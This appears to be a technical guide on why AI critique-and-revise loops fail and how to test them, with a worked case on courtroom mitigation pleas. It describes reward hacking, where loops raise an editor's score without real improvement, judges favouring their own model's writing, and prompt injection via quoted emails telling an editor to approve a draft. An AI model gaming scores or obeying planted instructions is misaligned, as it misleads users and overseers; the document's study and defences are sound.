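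## How the loop fails and how each failure shows

When a critique loop returns an answer no better than the first draft, the editor may have missed the fault, or the writer may have ignored a good critique. These problems need different fixes, and it is seldom clear from the final answer which one occurred. Logging every draft, critique and verdict is important because most of the signs described below appear only in the log.

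### The editor misses the fault

If the editor doesn't notice an error, it approves the draft, and the loop ends with the error still in place.

*RefineBench* indicates the scale of the problem. It has 1,000 tasks in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each comes with a checklist of about ten yes/no items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The model answers in the first of five turns and revises in the other four. It must work out what to improve on its own in one setting, while in the other it receives the checklist items that its last answer failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

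| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The writer, the problems and the number of turns are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from information about what the answer lacks. The large models could make the corrections but couldn't identify which ones were needed. In another test that supports this, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed. When models received feedback on only half the items, they corrected those but still did poorly on the rest.

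The contrast exaggerates how many errors the models overlooked. The checklist is also the marking scheme, and its items mostly come from a reference answer, so a sound answer can fail because it leaves out a point the question never mentioned. Part of the gap is therefore due to the lack of a written standard, which a team can supply.

Doubts about unaided correction go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on an answer key to decide when to stop revising. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds without it. Also without the key, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded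 that models revise well when they get reliable feedback, and that producing the feedback is the bottleneck.

Tests from 2026 are more encouraging, but mostly on tasks where checking is easy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models review their own answers without outside help. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% at finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, a task that is hard to do but easy to check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, it went from 11.0% to 13.5%, a difference that could be chance. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in a set of answers on its own and 89% with a user's feedback. A small model resolved 26% on its own and 53% with feedback.

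Better models won't necessarily close this gap. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than a stronger one did. The paper suggests that strong models already avoid shallow mistakes, so the errors they still make are deep ones. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models.

A failing editor approves nearly everything, usually with a short critique that restates the draft. DeepSeek-R1 behaved this way in *RefineBench*. It wrote about 70% less reasoning after the first turn, and in one example it judged by the third turn that the answer needed no substantive changes. A high approval rate could also mean that the drafts are good. Planting a few known errors in finished answers and counting how many the editor catches distinguishes the two cases.

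The first remedy is to give the editor something to check the draft against, such as explicit criteria, the source document or a test it can run. The half-checklist result suggests that this helps only with faults that the criteria, document or test covers.

### The editor invents faults

Because a request for criticism implies that there is something to criticise, the editor may report a fault that doesn't exist or a real one that doesn't matter. The writer will often change a sound answer in response.

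*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often revision corrects and spoils answers in 29 open-weight models. The recovery rate $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. As in Xie and colleagues' model of repeated rounds, revision raises accuracy only if the share of answers that are already right is below $R/(R+H)$. When Llama 3.1 70B answered yes/no questions about short passages, revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only when fewer than about 87% of the first answers are right. Because 89% were right, revision lowered accuracy, correcting 122 answers and spoiling 159.

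The reverse happened with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It changed 19.1% of its right answers on school mathematics to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers had been right. A loop that helps a weak writer can therefore harm a better one, even if the editor is no worse.

Across all the models Zhang tested, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the passage questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers to the passage questions, and all five lowered accuracy on average. The neutral instruction lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

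Newer and stronger models still turn correct choices into wrong ones when they review their work. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to choose between designs for the software that serves language models to users. The evidence came from a simulator with a deliberately planted flaw. In half the problems the flaw changed which design was best, and in the other half it distorted the figures without affecting the choice. After choosing, each model had to review its decision and name any flaw that mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol's review corrected 31 wrong choices and spoiled 10 right ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's corrected 17 and spoiled 15, a net gain of only two. An editor has to judge both whether a fault exists and whether it matters, and judging whether it exists is apparently easier.

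An unusually high revision rate is the clearest sign of harmful revision. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a rate as a warning that the prompt needs changing. The net score can hide harmful revisions. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

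The editor should be explicitly allowed to approve a draft, and the loop should revise only drafts that fail a check, as Reflect does by scoring them first. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) compared routine self-correction over four rounds with a method that writes a new answer only when a verifier rejects the old one. Routine correction made 13.95% of the right answers wrong, compared with 4.48% for the selective method, which also corrected far more of the wrong answers.

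Choosing which answers to revise can also fail. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on the passage questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything and 86.0% when the classifier chose what to revise. For a Qwen3 coding model on causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the revisions and eliminated the whole gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the records don't establish that every classifier had a clean test set.

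Another option is to edit the critique before the writer sees it. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) did this with AI reviews of research papers. Revising the reviews cut major unjustified criticism by 7.4 percentage points and removed nearly five concerns per paper, while coverage of real issues fell by only 0.3 points. For questions with a single right answer, a loop can revise several copies and take a majority vote, as in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), so that one harmful change gets outvoted. Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended writing, such as a letter to Ms Ortega.

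### The writer doesn't act on correct feedback

A correct critique doesn't help if the writer can't carry it out. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with feedback about as good as they could make it. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and any worked solution, and it explained what was wrong with each failed attempt without revealing the answer. The writer could try again for up to ten rounds.

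Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best writers ended 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3–8%. On multiple-choice tests, writers often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

The researchers had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to the writer's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. These percentages cover only the unsolved problems, and there may have been only a handful of those among the competition problems. The researchers found no cause for the failure. Neither the writer's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the topic predicted whether it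 would fail to use feedback.

Much newer models have nearly eliminated the problem on simple instructions. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program as the editor, so the feedback was always correct and complete. One task was to write a text with an exact word count that kept certain phrases, and the program reported the current count, the target and any missing phrase. Other tasks required particular words in particular places or limited the length of each sentence. After up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%.

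The other 17 models ranged from 92.8% to 17.4%, and size predicted the results poorly. On the word-count task, the old Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, succeeded only 30.0% of the time. When Llama and Qwen3 14B revised identical drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Drafting and revising well are evidently separate skills, so a team should test a candidate writer on both.

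The most reliable sign of this failure is a draft that repeats an earlier one word for word. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the task, contained such a repeat. Among the word-count runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after controlling for distance from the target.

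Deleting the earlier conversation is an obvious remedy for repeated drafts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the chance that the next draft would be new by 42 percentage points, but only 21.7% of those runs then succeeded, about 11 points more than with the history left in. *Feedback Friction* reports a similar result from generating 25 answers and discarding any the writer had already given, which helped but still left accuracy below the target. When a draft recurs, it is probably best to stop and give the job to a different writer. If the correction is mechanical, a program can insert the editor's wording, provided the editor is right.

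Sometimes the writer can't comply because the requests conflict. *Crafter* (2026), a system for drawing scientific figures, gives the example of a request to enlarge the title followed by one to reduce white space. The writer doesn't point out such conflicts, and the figure comes to follow its brief less closely even though no single round looks wrong. To prevent this, *Crafter* merges the corrections into one consistent specification for each new round.

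### The score rises and the quality doesn't

If the editor gives scores, a loop tends to find text that the editor scores highly, which is not always good text because the editor is an imperfect judge. The same thing happens in RLHF, where researchers call it reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 was both writer and editor for five rounds, using a rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human annotators graded every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

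The editor and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the editor's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed there, even when the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the exception, since the annotators agreed with the editor that it kept improving. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as judge does not alone explain the editor's inflated scores.

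The gap between the editor's ratings and the annotators' seems to have come from the conversation that the writer and editor shared. The gap was clear when both models saw the same number of earlier rounds, but it was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. It was also smaller with GPT-4, whose essays people rated more highly in the later rounds. The models are old and there were few essays, but the result is another reason to start the editor in a new context every round.

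Reward hacking has also occurred in loops that use measurements instead of opinions. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite code to improve an easily computed measure of performance. In 73.8% of the runs on code for graphics chips, and 46.8% of those on other algorithms, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not. These agents were optimising a number rather than answering a critique, so the rates don't carry over to a loop that edits letters. But the results show that running the code doesn't prevent reward hacking if the test is a poor substitute for the goal.

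A score can also rise just because the format of the answer changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined self-correction in models of up to about 12 billion parameters and found that most of the apparent effect came from answer format. For example, a revision might put the same answer in a form that the scoring program could read. That is useful, but a line in the first prompt may achieve it without a critique loop.

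The sign of this failure is a gap between the editor's scores and any measure that the loop doesn't use. Sudden jumps in score are also worth checking, and one remedy Zhao and colleagues tried was a self-critique triggered by such jumps. Apart from giving the editor a new context, the simplest precaution is to show the writer the editor's comments but not the score. For code, a team can keep some tests out of the loop. None of these steps proves that the answers are getting better, so an independent judge is still needed. Even a good outside measure loses its value once someone tunes the loop to raise it.

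### The editor favours its own model's writing

An editor may overrate a draft because the wording is what it would have produced itself. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, call this self-bias and define it as the average difference between the score $\hat{s}_i$ that a model gives its own answer and the answer's true score $s_i$:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{s}_i-s_i\big)$$

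Six models translated sentences into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, then criticised and revised the translations for ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 for a very bad translation to 0 for a perfect one. The true score usually came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation, and one person checked a sample from three of the models.

Judged against a human rater's scores, GPT-4 overrated its first translations from Yoruba by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 points to 17.6. The translations had not measurably improved. One sentence should have described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions later it had changed "rats without diabetes" to "non-diabetic rats" and raised its own score from −11 to a perfect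 0. The human score was −11 for both versions.

Selection explains part of the bias. The loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up, so it kept the versions the model overrated most. Xu and colleagues found the same effect without any critiques. When Llama 2 7B picked the best of several translations by its own score, the bias was 14.1 points with four to choose from and 20.9 with 32. In any loop where the writer's own model decides which version is better, more rounds give it more chances to choose badly.

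Style also affects the scores. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated translations from another system. After rewriting these translations in their own words, they rated the paraphrases more generously relative to the true scores, even though they were worse than the originals.

An editor goes easy on its own model partly because their tastes are similar, but it may also have learned the same falsehood. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a critique shares the misconception behind the draft, revision may only rephrase the error. The diabetic rats are also a fair example of this.

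A developer can test an editor for this bias by having it score a mix of its own model's answers and answers from people or other models, then comparing its scores with an outside reader's. It is also suspicious if the log shows scores rising from round to round while the edits only swap synonyms.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, accurate outside feedback reduced the bias and led to real improvements, but it came from a model that could read the reference translation, which ordinary users don't have. They also found less bias in larger versions of Llama 2. However, Lu and colleagues later found that more capable models were more likely to approve their own wrong answers, so using a larger model is not a dependable fix. An editor from another model family may help, but it can still share some of the writer's misconceptions, so it also needs the source to check facts.

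### Drafts grow longer and more alike

Omissions are easy for the editor to point out, and the writer naturally responds by adding text. A few rounds can turn a concise answer into a long one. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, even a single model revising its own answers padded them heavily.

Drafts don't always grow longer, though. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, with instructions to be clear and concise and to preserve the content. The first revision changed about 6% of the text, and the tenth changed almost nothing. With randomness turned off, the abstracts stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average, and their length settled too. The instruction to be concise presumably helped, and no separate editor was asking for additions.

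The abstracts in that experiment settled on whatever form GPT-5.5 prefers. An outside judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the final version for all ten abstracts it compared and found that the meaning had survived, but it is also a language model and may favour a similar style. If a loop draws every text towards one preferred style, a company's letters and a student's essays will gradually sound the same. This remains a reasonable suspicion, because the experiment followed each abstract separately and didn't measure whether they became more alike.

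A draft can stop changing while it is still bad. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, about 50% to 70% of the failed runs, depending on the task, ended with the same unsuccessful draft three times in a row.

A program can detect both trends by recording the word count in every round and the phrases that recur in answers to unrelated requests. The usual remedy for length is to put a word limit in the standard and have a program enforce it, but the writer may meet the limit by dropping a necessary qualification. In the refund reply, the sentence would be false without the words "of receiving the kettle". Sameness is harder to treat, though it helps to change only the passages that the editor has quoted and to leave good drafts alone.

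### Text inside the draft instructs the editor

An editor receives its instructions and the draft as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. If the draft quotes an email, a web page or a contract, the quotation may contain an instruction to any AI system that reads it, such as a request to approve the document, and the editor may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

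If a source contains a planted instruction, the writer may copy it into the draft, where the editor can no longer tell that it came from an outsider. The editor may then repeat the instruction in its critique, and the writer will treat it as legitimate feedback. A second model is therefore a weak safeguard if it reads the same untrusted text. The risk is greatest when outsiders supply the material and stand to gain from the verdict, as a customer does in a refund dispute.

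An editor influenced by quoted material may approve a draft without mentioning any of the rules, or ask for a change unrelated to them. Its verdict may also repeat wording from the quoted material. If removing a quotation that is irrelevant to the rules changes the verdict, that quotation is the likely cause.

The first precaution is to mark all outside text as material to judge and tell both models not to follow instructions in it. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the models still read the text. Limiting what a misled editor can do is more dependable. An editor doesn't need access to email or payments to criticise a letter, and a program can reject any verdict that doesn't address every rule. Where a wrong approval would be expensive, a person should read the answer before it goes out.

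### Signs, causes and first remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The editor approves nearly every draft, even those with planted errors | It misses faults | Give it explicit criteria, the source or a test |
| Nearly every draft gets "revise", and right answers turn wrong | It invents faults or inflates minor ones | Allow approval, and revise only drafts that fail a check |
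| A faulty draft comes back word for word | The writer can't carry out the critique | Stop, and try another writer or a direct replacement |
| One round's request undoes the last one's | The critiques conflict | Merge them into a single list of settled points |
| The editor's score climbs, but outside readers see no improvement | The loop is chasing the score | Start the editor in a new context and hide the score from the writer |
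| The score climbs while the edits only swap synonyms | The editor favours its own model's writing or shares its misconception | Use an editor from another family and give it the source |
| The word count grows every round | The editor keeps asking for additions | Set a word limit and have a program enforce it |
| Answers to unrelated requests share the same phrases | The loop imposes the model's preferred style | Change only the passages that the editor has quoted |
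| The verdict ignores the rules or echoes quoted material | Text in the draft is instructing the editor | Mark outside text as material to judge, and reject verdicts that skip a rule |

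## Testing the loop, with a worked case of court statements

You can test whether a critique loop helps by running it alongside simpler methods on the same requests and having an independent judge compare the results. Bøe (2023), in *LLM self-critique for task-oriented text generation*, did most of this for a task with no existing data, and published enough figures for others to redo the analysis. The Cambridge dissertation concerns pleas in mitigation, the statements in which people who have pleaded guilty in a UK court ask for a lighter sentence. Many defendants write their own because they can't afford a lawyer or want to speak to the judge directly. The models date from 2023, so the study's method is more useful than its scores.

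### Making the test set

Bøe knew of no dataset of such pleas and so began by writing 15 stories in the often clumsy words a defendant might use. Each describes a minor offence and anything that counts in the defendant's favour. Five stories were for training and ten for testing.

Bøe turned sentencing guidelines and lawyers' advice into 19 principles for the writer's prompt. The writer, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rarely broke six of them, so the editor checked only the other 13. One principle is to mention the defendant's age only if it is below 30 or above 79. Others forbid untrue information and exaggerated remorse.

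Bøe also wanted to train the open model Vicuna-13B as a small editor, and made 281 labels by hand for the training. Each label records whether one statement breaks one principle, and 132 of them record a breach. Nobody else checked the labels. GPT-4 labelled the same data, and on a sample of 20 it agreed with Bøe 10 times when it answered yes or no directly and 15 times when it explained its reasoning first. Some of the disagreements were due to mistakes in the human labels.

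### The arms and their scores

An arm is one version of the procedure under test. Every arm started with a draft by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For revision without critique, the writer received 13 instructions to rewrite, one per principle, whether or not the draft broke that principle. In the loops, the editor checked one principle at a time, and the writer revised only when the editor reported a breach, up to three times per principle. GPT-4 then gave the final statement one penalty point for each principle it broke. The table shows averages over 50 runs, five for each test story.

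| Arm | Rewrites per run | Mean penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 0 | 3.38 |
| Revision without critique | 13 | 2.60 |
| GPT-4 gives a verdict, the writer explains it | 1.44 | 2.20 |
| GPT-4 gives a verdict and an explanation | 3.86 | 1.56 |
| Untuned Vicuna gives a verdict, the writer explains it | not given | 3.06 |
| The same, with Vicuna tuned on Bøe's labels | not given | 3.14 |
| The same, with Vicuna tuned on GPT-4's labels | not given | 3.16 |

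The best loop made fewer than a third as many rewrites as revision without critique, and its statements broke fewer principles. Part of its advantage may be that it left good passages alone, since GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes changed text that didn't need changing.

Fine-tuning Vicuna brought no visible gain. Its error on the validation examples fell during training, but those examples came from the same five stories as the training data, so this was weak evidence that it would do better on new defendants. Holding out whole stories is safer. The tuned models mainly learned the format, replying with only "yes" or "no" where the untuned model kept generating text.

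### Redoing the statistics

Bøe reports that the best loop beat revision without critique by more than five standard errors. A standard error estimates how far an average would typically move if someone repeated the experiment. The figure comes from dividing the 1.04-point gap by 0.20, the standard error of the loop's average. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the average for revision without critique, and it treats the 50 runs as independent.

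They aren't independent, as Bøe acknowledges in a footnote. Five runs on Jack's story share whatever makes Jack's story hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging repeated answers to the same question first, then working with the difference between the two methods on each question. This also removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The dissertation gives the averages for each story, so anyone can do this:

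| Story | Single draft | Revision without critique | Best loop | Gain of loop over revision without critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Charlotte | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Robert | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Aleksander | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| David | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Paul | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Olivia | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Melissa | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
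| Lauren | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With $d_i$ as the gain on story $i$, $\bar d$ as the average gain and $n=10$ stories, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}=\frac{0.956}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.30$$

The gain of 1.04 points is about 3.4 standard errors, with 9 degrees of freedom. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The loop therefore probably lowered GPT-4's penalty count, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.7 points.

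Other comparisons are less certain. Revision without critique improved on the single draft by 0.78 points, with an interval from about 0 to 1.6. Bøe concludes that explanations are valuable, but stories scored only 0.56 points higher on the story averages when GPT-4 explained its own verdicts than when the writer explained them. The standard error was 0.46, so the difference could easily be chance. The effect of fine-tuning is also uncertain. Tuning on the human labels changed the average by 0.08, give or take 0.8, and ten stories are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

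Bøe chose the winner by first trying 16 setups with 20 runs each, then giving seven of them 30 more. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to pick a lucky one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in loops that rewrite a prompt and keep the version that scores best. When the loops used 16 items to choose, the apparent gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on fresh items changed by −2.2 and 0. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the gains on fresh items were 4.3 and 1.8.

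In the court case, the 50 runs evidently include the first 20, because 16 × 20 plus 7 × 30 gives the dissertation's total of 530 judged statements. In the 30 later runs, the average was 1.47 for the best loop and 2.77 for revision without critique. This gap is wider than in the first 20 runs, so early luck did not create it. But the later runs used the same ten stories, so only a test on new stories could show whether the best loop just happens to suit these ten.

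### When the editor is also the judge

GPT-4 checked the statements against 13 principles inside the loop and then judged them against the same 13 principles, so some of the measured gain may only reflect GPT-4's consistency with its own earlier judgments. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the text in every arm, so any bias GPT-4 has toward its style should mostly cancel out. But if GPT-4 can't detect a certain fault, that fault survives the loop and doesn't lower the score in the evaluation.

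A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $d$ the share of real violations the judge detects and $f$ the share of compliant cases it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a violation rate of

$$p = v\,d+(1-v)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{p-f}{d-f}$$

Out of 13 principles, the 2.60 penalties for revision without critique are a reported violation rate of 20%, and the 1.56 for the loop are 12%. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose GPT-4 wrongly flags 5% of compliant cases in both arms and detects 80% of real violations in the arm without critique. The true rate in that arm is then also 20%. If GPT-4 also detects 80% in the loop arm, the true rate there is about 9%, so the loop reduces violations by more than the reported rates suggest. If it detects only 40%, because the loop has already removed the faults GPT-4 can detect, the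 true rate is 20% and the loop has not reduced violations. This last case is extreme, since removing detectable faults should lower the true rate unless the rewrites add undetectable ones. But nothing in the dissertation rules out a case between these two.

### Checking the judge against people

We can fix this by having people label some of the same answers to estimate $d$ and $f$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction above to a judge that marks answers right or wrong, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the test and the human-labelled sample. In one of its examples, the judge recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 human labels.

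The labels used to measure the judge's errors should come from every arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates on two systems can lead to wrong conclusions. The quantity $d-f$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, a Mistral judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. In the worst case Fiedler found, using a single set of error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. This problem is likely in a loop arm, because the editor changes which faults are left for the judge to find.

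Bøe checked the judge, GPT-4, on 20 statements. Its total matched the human reader's for half of them and was one point off for nearly all the rest, but matching totals can conceal errors that cancel out. GPT-4 missed breaches of the principle on making amends five times, and wrongly reported exaggerated emotion, a misdescribed character and invented facts three times each. The statements also came from the training stories, and the only human reader was the person who had designed the loop. A better check would compare GPT-4's verdicts on each principle with those of at least two readers, using final statements from each arm and without telling the readers which arm produced which.

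### A judge from another family

A judge model can favour its own work even when the criteria are clear yes/no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas", in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On medical conversations, where the criteria are subjective, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

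*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 were close to neutral. So it makes sense to measure a judge's bias before correcting for it, and to check whether the conclusion holds with a different judge. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but judges from Anthropic and Moonshot both put a Qwen model first.

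*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is a good example to follow. One of the researchers labelled 48 cases without seeing the original judge's decisions, and a judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the same cases. Claude agreed with the researcher at least as often as the original judge did. Claude then rescored 12 test tasks, and its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judge. The improvement was therefore not the result of a judge favoring its own model family, though 12 tasks are too few to say how large it was.

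### Blind comparisons of similar length

The judge shouldn't know which arm of the test an answer came from. That means hiding labels, showing pairs in random order and deleting giveaways such as "Here is the revised statement". *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) did this with 72 research ideas and judges from outside the writer's model family. Refined ideas averaged 6.87 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.31 for unrefined ones.

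However, hiding names does little to reduce self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that it removed only about 8% of the bias. Testing therefore needs both blinding and a judge from another model family.

The test should control for length, since loops tend to add text and readers may mistake longer answers for better ones. In the court case, a longer plea has more room for the facts that the principles require, but also for invented ones. Bøe's result tables don't give lengths, so we can't tell which effect was larger. The simplest control is to set the same word limit for every arm. Reporting the win rate separately for pairs of nearly equal length also helps. If the loop wins only when its answer is longer, the baseline should be instructed to write more.

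### What to count besides the average

The share of pleas with no violations would directly measure how many were fit to read in court. An average of 1.56 penalties doesn't measure this, because half the pleas could be perfect while the other half have about three violations each.

The violation rate for each principle matters too, because the principles aren't equally important. Violating one by mentioning that a defendant is 45 is harmless. But in one of the dissertation's examples, a statement claims that Jack has done voluntary work, which his story never mentions. If he read that out, he would be misleading the court. A loop that fixed three harmless violations and added one unsupported claim like this would lower the total by two, even though a defendant shouldn't use the resulting statement.

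A test should also count the drafts that the loop made worse. For Chloe's story, the easiest one, single drafts averaged 0.8 penalties, but drafts rewritten 13 times without a critique averaged 2.4. The clearest way to count them is to save the first draft from each run, judge it together with the final answer and report how many improved, stayed level or got worse. In *Refine-n-Judge*, a loop that rejects bad revisions did about as well as one that accepts every revision when there were few rounds, but it won up to 72.5% of comparisons when there were more. A short trial can therefore miss the harm that a long loop does.

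### Baselines with the same computation

A loop takes many more model calls than a single draft, and extra calls usually help however they are used. A fair test therefore compares the loop with a simpler method that uses the same number of calls.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to compare methods at equal token use. For each of 150 mathematics questions, a model wrote 16 independent answers. Mirzaei used these to work out how accurate a majority vote would be with any number of answers up to 16, and how many tokens it would use. He then compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, Self-Refine got 66.7% of questions right using about 2,600 tokens per question, while majority voting got 73.0% right with the same number.

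Across six combinations of model and test, no method was reliably better than voting, and methods in which a model inspected its own work scored below voting in all 18 comparisons. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters and no written standard or outside editor, so these results don't show what a strong editor can do. *CoRefine* (2026) had a better result by using the model's confidence to decide when to revise. It averaged between 1.4 and 4.8 attempts per problem, while majority voting used its full allowance, so it needed two to four times less computation.

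In one of Mirzaei's methods, the smallest model was supposed to retry whenever it judged its answer wrong, but it approved every answer and so never revised a draft. The method's score still looked respectable for how little compute it used. Anyone testing a loop should therefore report how often it revised.

Majority voting doesn't work for pleas in mitigation, so the natural baseline is best-of-N, where several drafts are written and a model keeps the one in which it counts the fewest broken principles. Bøe did not test this, but the published figures put bounds on its score. They give the average and range of penalties over the five single drafts for each story, and penalties are whole numbers. Jack's drafts averaged 5.8 with a range of 2, so the best of them must have had exactly 5. The same calculation for all ten stories puts the average penalty of the best drafts between 1.3 and 2.2.

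Choosing the best of five drafts would therefore have beaten revision without critique (2.60) and might have matched the best loop (1.56). It would have taken five drafts and five GPT-4 evaluations, while the loop needed one draft, about four rewrites and up to 17 GPT-4 checks. The comparison favors best-of-five because the same GPT-4 scores would both select and grade the draft, though the loop had a milder form of that advantage.

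Two other baselines are worth running. One gives the writer the full standard and lets it reason for as many tokens as the loop would use before giving a single answer. The other spends the money on a stronger writer instead. In the court case, GPT-4 would write the plea, which Bøe suggests for future work. Cost comparisons should include the text that models read as well as the text they write. Mirzaei first counted only written tokens, and the small models' best-of-N results looked worse once the count included the tokens used to reread eight drafts.

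### How many prompts a test needs

If a judge compares the loop's answer with a baseline's for each prompt, a useless loop should win half the time. The number of pairs needed to detect a real advantage depends on how large it is. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a general formula for testing a proportion. When the comparison is with an even split, it becomes

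$$N \ge \left(\frac{0.5\,z_1+z_2\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w-0.5}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $w$ the true win rate one hopes to detect. The usual choices are a 5% risk of a false alarm ($z_1=1.96$) and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect, called 80% power ($z_2=0.84$). For a true win rate of 55%,

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

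| True win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
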